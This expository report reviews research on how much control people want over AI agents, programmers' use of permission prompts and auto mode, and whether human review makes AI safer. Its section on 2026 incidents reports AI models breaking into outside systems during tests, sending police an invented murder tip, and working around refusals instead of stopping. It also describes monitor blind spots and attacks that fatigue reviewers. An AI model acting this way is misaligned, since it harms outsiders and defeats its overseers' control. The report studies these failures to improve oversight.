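The figures for men and women come from a statistical model that adjusts for their attitudes and mood, so they don't average to the figures in the first column. Women were less willing in every role, and the gap was widest for the doctor, at 14.5 points. It hardly changed with how much people trusted online information, how optimistic they were or how anxious they felt.

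The companion is the role most like an AI agent, despite its name, because the statement mentioned day-to-day tasks. It was also the most popular role. In the other three, AI would replace a professional whom people already let advise them, teach their children or examine them. People who refuse an AI doctor therefore mostly want another human to have control. This fits the 43-country patient survey, in which most people wanted doctors to have the final say.

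People in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the most willing overall, and people in France, Sweden and Britain were among the least. Sex, trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness together explained only about 28 percent of the variation between countries. After adjusting for them, the most and least willing countries were still nearly 30 points apart.

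The remaining 30 points reflect everything the researchers didn't measure, not only culture. Yankouskaya and colleagues discuss trust in government, shortages of services, the stigma of mental illness and the strictness of social norms as possible explanations, but tested none of them. They did the fieldwork in July and August 2023, when few people had used anything like today's agents, so the percentages are probably out of date. The order of the countries may have changed less.

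### Income and dangerous roads

Most of the willing countries are poorer than most of the unwilling ones. The best data on whether income matters come from *Public opinion on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter, 2015). In July 2014, the researchers paid people 30 cents each to fill in an online questionnaire and received 4,886 usable responses from 109 countries. They compared the 40 countries that had at least 25 respondents.

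How much people enjoyed driving manually was practically unrelated to their country's income (a correlation of −0.01). This was the survey's closest measure of attachment to control, and it shows no sign that people in rich countries are more attached to control.

People in countries with higher incomes (−0.45) and better school results (−0.50) tended to be less comfortable with a car that has no steering wheel, while those in countries with more road deaths per vehicle (0.48) tended to be more comfortable. All three correlations fall just short of the strict threshold for statistical significance that Kyriakidis and colleagues set, so they are suggestive at best.

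The link with road deaths makes sense if people want control as a means to an end, such as safety. A driverless car would improve safety more in a country with dangerous human drivers than in Sweden. But richer countries also have safer roads and better schools, and the correlation between income and deaths per vehicle is −0.88. With only 40 countries, nobody can separate the effects of income, road safety and schooling from each other, or from culture.

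### Saying yes to everything

People in some countries are more inclined to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Yankouskaya and colleagues' study is very vulnerable to this bias, because agreeing with any of its four statements meant choosing to delegate. Someone who agreed out of politeness would appear enthusiastic about AI. The bias could account for much of the 30-point gap.

Differences in how people use rating scales can't explain everything, though. Ge and colleagues' Chinese participants rated control lower than European Americans did but connection higher, so they weren't simply choosing higher or lower numbers throughout. In the driving survey, people in poorer countries were no more likely to agree that manual driving is enjoyable or that full automation is silly, as they would have been if they had just agreed more with every statement.

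Rankings are a better safeguard, because nobody can put every option first. In *Shared Autonomy to Reduce Sedentary Behavior Among Sit-Stand Desk Users*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people in the United States and 129 in India to rank four desks after watching videos of them. The user moved the first desk with buttons. The second sent a reminder every 30 minutes and moved only if the user agreed. The third asked each morning how often it should move, then followed that schedule by itself. The fourth moved every 30 minutes without asking.

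Participants in India ranked the fully automatic desk higher than Americans did, so the difference between the countries also appears in rankings, which politeness can't easily distort. But they ranked the desk that asks each morning lower than Americans did, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that Indians want more automation. People in both countries liked the fully automatic desk least.

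The participants also filled in the desirability-of-control scale, one of the questionnaires that failed to predict what people would pay in the lottery experiment. Americans scored about 102 and Indians about 99, a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Within India, people who reported a stronger wish for control were more likely to say they would adopt an automatic desk, the reverse of what the theory predicts. This may be another case of people agreeing with everything. The result means that scores on the scale are a poor explanation for the gap between the two countries.

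### Exposure, trust and shortages

Experience with the technology might matter too. About 47 percent of Kim and colleagues' Indian participants had used a sit-stand desk, compared with 33 percent of the Americans, and people who had used one were more willing to adopt an automatic version at work. Some of the apparent difference between countries could therefore come from experience. But in Ge and colleagues' study, the Chinese participants were the least familiar with AI and still gave control the lowest rating.

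Online surveys introduce a related bias. Nearly everybody in Sweden uses the internet, so a Swedish online sample can resemble the whole population. In India or Egypt, people who answer online surveys are more likely than the rest of the population to be young, educated and living in a city, and such people tend to like new technology in any country.

Trust was the strongest predictor that Yankouskaya and colleagues found. The chance that someone would accept an AI doctor rose from 30 percent among people with fairly low trust in online information to 55 percent among those with fairly high trust. That looks like an instrumental reason, since people who trust the information probably expect a better diagnosis. The survey didn't measure trust in governments or companies, which could explain more of the gap, because someone who believes that the state will punish a careless company has less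 need to check its software.

Countries differed least over the AI doctor and most over the mental health adviser, where stigma may matter as much as supply. This suggests that shortages of doctors are not the main reason for the differences, because if they were, countries should have differed most over the AI doctor. A shortage is still a plausible reason for accepting an AI doctor. A patient who lives hours from a clinic has no alternative to the AI, while a patient in Stockholm can see a good doctor, so the two could give opposite answers even if they wanted the same amount of control.

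### Japan and other exceptions

Countries that are both rich and interdependent are the most useful test, because the cultural and economic explanations predict different answers there. Japan is the obvious case. In two 2014 surveys by Schoettle and Sivak, cited by Kyriakidis and colleagues, more than 84 percent of respondents in China and India had a positive opinion of self-driving vehicles, compared with 57 percent in the United States, Britain and Australia together and 43 percent in Japan. Some 41 percent of Japanese respondents were interested in having the technology in their own car, about half the share in China or India.

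If seeing themselves as interdependent with others made people willing to give up control, Japan should have been closer to China than to Britain. Instead, its results resemble those of other rich countries with safe roads. Unfamiliarity may have contributed, since in a 2013 survey only 29 percent of Japanese respondents knew about automated driving, compared with 64 percent in China. The figures are old and cover a single technology, so they are evidence against the cultural explanation but don't refute it.

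South Korea is also hard to explain by culture. It is usually classed as interdependent and as a country with strict social norms, which Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest should make people more comfortable with rule-following machines. Yet it ranked in the middle of their 35 countries for willingness to delegate to AI, along with Mexico and Brazil, even though pilots from all three had been among the keenest on automation. Uncertainty avoidance doesn't explain the results any better. France scores high on Hofstede's measure of it and Sweden and Britain score low, but all three were among the least willing to delegate to AI.

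The experiment with real money in France and Japan is closer to a proper test. It found self-reliance in both countries, which is evidence against the idea that this motive is mainly Western. Differences in what people expect from machines, and in what alternatives they have to them, probably explain more of the gap between countries than differences in how much people value control for its own sake.

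## How much control do people keep over AI agents?

Most people say they want to share tasks with an AI agent and have it check with them before it does something they can't undo. Programmers are the heaviest users of agents. Many stop approving individual steps but still make most of the decisions about what the agent should build. There is much less evidence on how people use agents that shop or send email.

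### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 45 tasks in nine areas of life. For one task from each area, each of their 289 respondents said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it. They answered "the entire amount" 15 percent of the time and "none" 16 percent. More than two thirds of the answers fell in between.

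| Area | Example of a task | Average answer, from 0 (none) to 4 (all) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
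| Creative work | Drafting a story | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

The averages don't show how often people refused outright. For mental health, 32 percent of answers were "none", about three times the share for travel. Travel included packing lists and restaurant suggestions, so its high average doesn't mean that people would let an agent pay for their flights.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with almost half a point more automation, while each extra point of worry about losing fulfilment went with a drop of less than a tenth of a point. This suggests that people decide mostly on practical grounds. But asking someone whether she trusts an agent to complete a task is close to asking whether she would let it, so the link may look stronger than it is. People who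 had already used AI for a task also wanted more automation of it. Privacy worries made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for the other factors.

Neither income nor political views made a significant difference. Wheeler and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex and education but don't report separate results for them, so their survey doesn't help explain why women refuse machines more often than men. All the respondents had used AI and 62 percent felt positive about it, so the general public would probably hand over less control.

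Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final decision. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8 percent of the 2,156 usable written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override the agent's actions. Nearly half included a request to carry out the task. The question was about how the AI should do the task, not who should have the final say, so many people may have taken approval for granted. The share of people who want this control is probably well above 8.8 percent, but these answers can't show by how much.

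### What workers want and what experts think necessary

On paid work, Wheeler and colleagues cite *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), in which Shao, Zope and colleagues examined 844 tasks in 104 American professions. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an agent. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

This difference may have causes other than attachment to control. The experts were judging what the technology requires, while workers may also be thinking of their liability, their jobs or details of the task that an AI expert doesn't know. And for slightly more than half the tasks, workers wanted no more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

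Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so experts would probably consider less human involvement necessary now. If workers' wishes have changed more slowly, the difference between how much involvement workers want and how much experts consider necessary has grown.

### Students and an email sent without asking

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) surveyed 64 students, nearly all in computer science, and found very little support for full delegation (6 percent) or full manual control (5 percent). Another 42 percent were comfortable sharing control, and 33 percent preferred to do most of the work themselves with occasional help.

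The researchers then watched 20 of these students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can search files, browse the web and send messages. The students rated each of five tasks on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
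| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing anyone a draft. All 20 students called this the riskiest part of the task, even though the email went to a test account. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited.

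Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked first. This regret also appeared in the scheduling task, where the agent surprised eight of the students by saving a file without mentioning it.

Most delegation regret seems instrumental, though it might look like attachment to control. The student who had asked for the email to go out said a review would have been a chance to add or remove something. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so its quality may have bothered some students. A student would show attachment to control only if she wanted to press "send" herself even when the email was identical to the one she would have written.

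The comparison with the graded assignment is more informative. Submitting the wrong file could have hurt a student more than sending a clumsy email, yet students felt little need for the agent to ask first, because the agent only told them which file to submit. Pochampally and colleagues infer that people insist on approving an action when it is irreversible and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone aren't enough. That is plausible, but only one of the five tasks had this combination, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. Students might also not have regretted using an agent that showed them a draft.

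After the experience, 18 of the 20 students considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

### What programmers do with permission requests

The best data on real use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

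According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Even careful users could approve that many requests, since most are for harmless commands. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. But someone who asks to see a plan probably expects to change it, which would also raise the rejection rate.

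Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, half of the people using the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow much more than they seem to. For example, a rule that permits any Python command lets the agent do almost anything, because the agent can write the program itself. A quarter of sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

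In August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for its individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic published its figures to argue for this change, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Its staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, but it is the default there too. As auto mode becomes the default for customers, the number of people using it will be a weaker measure of what users prefer.

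Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in at most 73 percent of the actions, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. As a rough indication of how control varies with the task, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

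People therefore supervise complex work less closely, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical. But complex work isn't necessarily risky. Anthropic also had its model rate each action for risk and for how independently the agent was working, and few kinds of action scored high on both. Agents sent meeting reminders largely on their own but retrieved patients' medical records mostly on explicit instructions. This suggests companies keep closer control where a mistake could do harm. The evidence is only moderate, because the ratings come from a model and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.

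### Agents that shop and send email

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises an agent that acts "proactively" to help people meet their goals. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is less than 3 percent of the two countries' population.

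Regular use is lower. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said about a quarter of those who had set it up used it every day. Many people connect Muse to their email or calendar. Others shop with it, and many of these shoppers spend more than 200 dollars per purchase on average.

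As with robotaxis, a small willing minority can produce impressive numbers, so Muse's growth doesn't contradict surveys in which most people are wary. It also doesn't show that these users have given up the final say. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it, while a second agent checks that it does nothing the user hasn't approved. Someone buying a coat this way may examine the coat, the price and the shop before approving the purchase, or may approve it without looking.

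*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The fee would give shoppers a reason to suspect that Muse favours the businesses that pay. If shoppers then approve fewer purchases, that will be some evidence of how much distrust of the provider matters when people spend their own money.

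### Why people use less control than they ask for

Part of the gap between surveys and behaviour comes from comparing different tasks. Programmers can test code before they release it and undo most changes. The students also felt much less need for the agent to ask before searching files than before sending an email, although several were concerned that it read unrelated financial documents during the search. There is no contradiction in letting an agent edit code freely but insisting on reading emails before it sends them.

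Convenience probably explains much of the rest. It's easy to say in a survey that you want to approve every action, but in real use each approval interrupts whatever you're doing. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes than those who don't. Approvals do take time, but that figure doesn't measure how much, because busy programmers may be more likely to turn auto mode on.

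Users can also lose control through habituation, without choosing to give it up. After approving fifty harmless commands, a user may stop reading the requests, though a survey would still record her as approving every action. Anthropic found that testers missed dangerous commands more often as sessions went on, which is consistent with habituation.

People may also learn that the agent is reliable. In Anthropic's data, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent.

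But this comparison probably exaggerates how much people change. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026. To reach 750 sessions by then, someone had to average about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have been willing to delegate from the start, while those who disliked it had stopped using it. Comparing the same people's early and later sessions would show how much they changed.

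Convenience and the choice of tasks seem to matter more than long experience. Newer users already skipped approval in a fifth of their sessions, even though they had to change the default setting to do so. But the first people to try a programming agent were probably more willing to delegate than most, so later users may be slower to give up manual control.

### Do experienced users give up control?

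Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps than new users but interrupt the agent more often. They interrupt it in around 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

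Interruptions may rise with experience for reasons other than closer watching. An agent that never pauses for approval gives its user more opportunities to interrupt, and experienced people may set it harder tasks. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People seem to intervene less when there is less to correct, as we would expect if they want control in order to get good results.

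Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In 32 percent of interruptions, users were supplying missing information or correcting the agent. In 17 percent, the agent was slow or doing too much. In another 14 percent, users wanted to take the next step themselves or had received enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or supply missing information in about three turns out of a hundred, and take over in about one.

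The agent also leaves some decisions to the user. It stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. A user who approves everything automatically may therefore still make several important decisions in a session.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how users and agents divided decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A model classified each decision as the user's or the agent's, so the percentages are approximate, but the difference is large.

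People who know a subject well delegate more of the work in it. A typical instruction from an expert led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of work experts do. Among sessions with similar work and models, each step up a five-level scale of expertise added about 9 percent to the number of actions, or roughly 40 percent from bottom to top. Experts can probably delegate more because they give clearer instructions and recognise bad results.

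Experienced programmers therefore give up most of their control over how the agent works but keep most of their control over its goals. This is sensible when they can test whether the code works. In law or medicine, checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it, and the traveller to Rome can't try out a hotel room before her agent pays for it. In those cases, even experienced people may have good reason to keep approving individual steps.

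## Does a human in the loop make AI safer?

A human in the loop makes an AI system safer if that person can recognise its mistakes and stop them, but in experiments people often can't. When an AI system is better at a task than the person checking it, giving the person the final say usually makes the results worse. But most of these experiments measure average accuracy, while safety can depend on a few serious mistakes, so they don't show whether people should check agents that act in the world.

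A reviewer can sometimes recognise a mistake because she has information the machine lacks, such as a customer's call that morning to withdraw his request. Otherwise she needs the skill and time to judge the case herself. Her errors also have to differ from the machine's, because if a doctor and an AI system both mistake the same rare disease for flu, the doctor's review won't catch the error. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop the action. An airline's second pilot meets all these conditions, which helps explain why European researchers found no adequate substitute for one. Someone who answers an agent's requests between meetings may have only the authority to stop it.

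### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Even a good reviewer overturns some decisions that were right. Let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose an agent handles 100 refund claims and gets 90 right. A human reviewer then corrects half of the 10 errors, adding 5 right decisions, but overturns one in ten of the right decisions, removing 9. The company ends up with 86 right decisions instead of 90. If the agent had got only 70 right, the same reviewer would have raised the total to 78. She breaks even when the agent is right about 83 percent of the time, so a review that helps today may do harm after the agent's next upgrade, even if she works as before.

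The formula gives every mistake the same weight. If each error she corrects would have cost the company twice as much as each one she introduces, her review is worth having even when the agent is right 90 percent of the time.

### People and AI together in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results bear directly on having a human in the loop.

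The loss came from cases where the AI outperformed the person, and adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where the person was stronger, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Combinations also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though their average gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

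One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They didn't test this directly, but it would explain the different results.

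Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers found by October 2026. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35).

The larger loss doesn't show that people have become worse partners for AI, because the margins of error overlap. The exact figures also deserve some caution, because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with fairly limited human checks. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence for the pattern they both found.

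### Doctors with and without AI

Diagnosis is a good place to look for a useful human check, because doctors are skilled and take the task seriously. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians with an AI system that commented on where its assessment differed from theirs. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, cases with or without GPT-5's suggestions. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their own system for rare diseases with 23 doctors and 1,287 past cases.

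| Study | Measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Average accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Rare disease handled correctly at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

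In every study, the AI alone scored highest, although in Everett and colleagues' trial its lead over doctors using AI was not statistically significant. The percentages aren't comparable between rows because the cases and scoring differ.

In the kidney trial, doctors lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice from GPT-5 than by following bad advice. Those in the AI group answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and the suggestion was right. The doctors corrected themselves in 85 of these cases and kept a wrong answer in the other 93. Only one of 69 answers that had been right became wrong after the doctor saw a mistaken suggestion.

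Other studies found similar rates of correction. In *RareLens*, the system's advice led doctors to correct about half of their errors in screening and in the first diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual doctors corrected 35 to 47 percent of their errors.

It doesn't follow that hospitals should let AI diagnose alone. A written case sets out the relevant facts, but a real patient may mention something important while leaving, which gives the doctor information the AI lacks. A reviewer needs that kind of advantage. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat people in only a third of comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. Simulated consultations are closer to ordinary visits than written cases are. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic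 Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors found the right diagnosis in 75 percent of consultations with AI and 65 percent without it.

However, even the newest of these trials used models weaker than today's. On written cases, at least, the gap between AI alone and doctors with AI has probably grown, unless doctors have become much better at recognising good advice.

### Automation bias

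Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Most doctors in the kidney trial did the opposite. Automation bias is more dangerous, because a reviewer who copies the machine's errors can't catch them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7 percent of the time when the AI was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent when the AI was wrong.

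Part of that drop reflects the benefit of correct advice, so a comparison with unaided people is a better test of harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes such a comparison with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level reached without AI. Training people to use AI doesn't seem to protect them enough. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, and mistakes in the advice lowered the other group's score by 14 points, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

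In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that explained itself, but *Cognitive reshaping* warns that an explanation can also increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Both could be true if explanations make people follow the AI more often, whether or not it is right.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, the researchers couldn't distinguish clinical notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison could easily miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a serious error.

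The kidney specialists may have resisted bad advice because they had already committed to an answer. If so, asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output would protect them from its errors but also lead them to reject some of its good advice.

### Why repeated approvals stop working

An agent's approval requests are especially likely to produce automation bias, because users who read them carefully almost never find anything wrong. This probably helps explain why Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often as their sessions went on.

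In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants dealt with an agent that sometimes tried to do more than its task required. Those who answered step-by-step requests approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or about 40 percent, but their review still helped because they refused the rest. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who answered requests.

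Some users can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 105 of them, failures of user review contributed to the damage. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear how the files would be affected. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report damage they prevented.

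Repeated approvals of the same kind of action may therefore be weak evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

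### How people react to an overseer

Human oversight can also affect the behaviour of the people it is meant to serve. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) tested for reactance, a hostile response to a perceived loss of freedom. Participants decided how much money to share with another person, and an AI tool trained on earlier decisions predicted each participant's choice.

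People who saw their prediction before deciding shared less than people who received no prediction. In another version, an earlier participant acted as a "human overseer" and decided whether to pass the prediction on. Sharing fell most when the overseer deliberately withheld it.

This fits the finding that people paid more to keep a choice from another person than from a coin toss. But the overseer wasn't checking for mistakes, and participants may have wondered what the hidden prediction was, so the experiment gives little evidence about safety. It does suggest that people won't always welcome a human who controls what an AI system tells them.

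### What would have stopped the incidents of 2026?

The case for human checks is stronger for agents than for written diagnosis exercises, because agents act. Nobody can unsend an email, and a deleted record may be gone for good. Refusing a sound action often delays the work by only a few minutes, while allowing a bad one can harm people who never agreed to use the agent. A reviewer who would lower accuracy in a written exercise could therefore still make an agent safer.

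AI agents acted outside their limits in 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached real systems during safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic eventually described four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

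The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in its own tests, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, an Anthropic model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed with milder cases, including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how, on 18 July, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only in October, when they found it marked as spam in the website's records. Anthropic considers the practical impact of these milder cases minimal.

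These events show that an agent can affect outsiders for weeks or months before anyone notices. We can't infer from them how often agents misbehave in normal use, because most of them happened in tests, and the hacking exercises ran without the safeguards that ordinary users get.

Limits on access would probably have helped most. Anthropic believes that none of its four hacking incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. A person sets such a limit once, before the work starts, and doesn't have to stay alert for hours. But someone has to check that the limit works, and here nobody checked well enough. A limit also covers only what its author thought of. The instructions in place before the false tip forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but they "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic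 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). And many agents are useless without internet access, such as those that book flights.

Requiring human approval would almost certainly have stopped the police tip, because anybody asked whether to send invented evidence to murder detectives would say no. It would have helped much less in the hacking exercises, where each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Their purpose was to attack the target, so a reviewer who believed the target was simulated would have approved the attack.

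Live monitoring looks promising, though software has to do most of the watching. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the software that screens actions in its programming agent would have blocked two of the three incidents it examined in depth. These incidents were already known, however, and new ones may be harder to catch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human, who then investigates one alarm instead of reading thousands of commands.

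Anthropic found its incidents by auditing records afterward, but this was slow. A search of about 141,000 records of past tests found three incidents but missed a fourth from January, which the company found only in August. The company then used software to scan about 481 million records, far more than people could read. An audit can't undo the harm, but it lets the developer warn the victims and fix the cause. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in their case "unacceptable".

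One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed the most worrying hacking incident because it relied on the agent's written reasoning, which mistakenly treated the target as simulated. A human who relied on the agent's account might have made the same mistake, so a reviewer needs independent evidence, such as a record of which outside systems the agent contacted.

These failures came from misjudging whether to act at all, not from a lack of skill. The agents were very good at hacking, and recognising the false tip required no expertise. An ordinary person may judge whether to act better than a highly capable agent does. The 2024 meta-analysis found gains when the human was the stronger partner, which gives some reason to expect a human check to help with this kind of judgement, even when the agent is much better at the task itself. That reason is weak, because the 2026 meta-analysis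 found no such clear gain.

### When a human check adds safety

A human check is most likely to add safety when requests are rare and concern actions that would be hard to undo. If agents asked only about the 0.8 percent of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's data, users would see one request for every 125 actions. Software would have to identify those actions, and if it missed one, a dangerous action would go ahead without a human check. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the request should show whether the user can recover from the action.

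The reviewer should also do a part of the work that suits her. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better when they divided the work. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense for a person to decide what an agent may do and whom it may contact, while software checks thousands of individual commands.

People can't learn to catch errors if they never find out which decisions were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative signs that human–AI combinations did better when participants learned the outcomes. An organisation could also plant known errors among the requests and count how many its reviewers catch and how many sound actions they reject.

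A refusal has to end the task, or at least that approach to it. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies permission, and Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed in October to agents working around restrictions instead of stopping. A reviewer who can reject only one step at a time may get a different request a moment later.

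If the machine is clearly better at the task and its mistakes are easy to reverse, having a person check every decision will probably do more harm than good. That person can help more by setting limits beforehand and auditing a sample of decisions soon afterwards.

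## Do human-in-the-loop laws rest on safety or on attachment to control?

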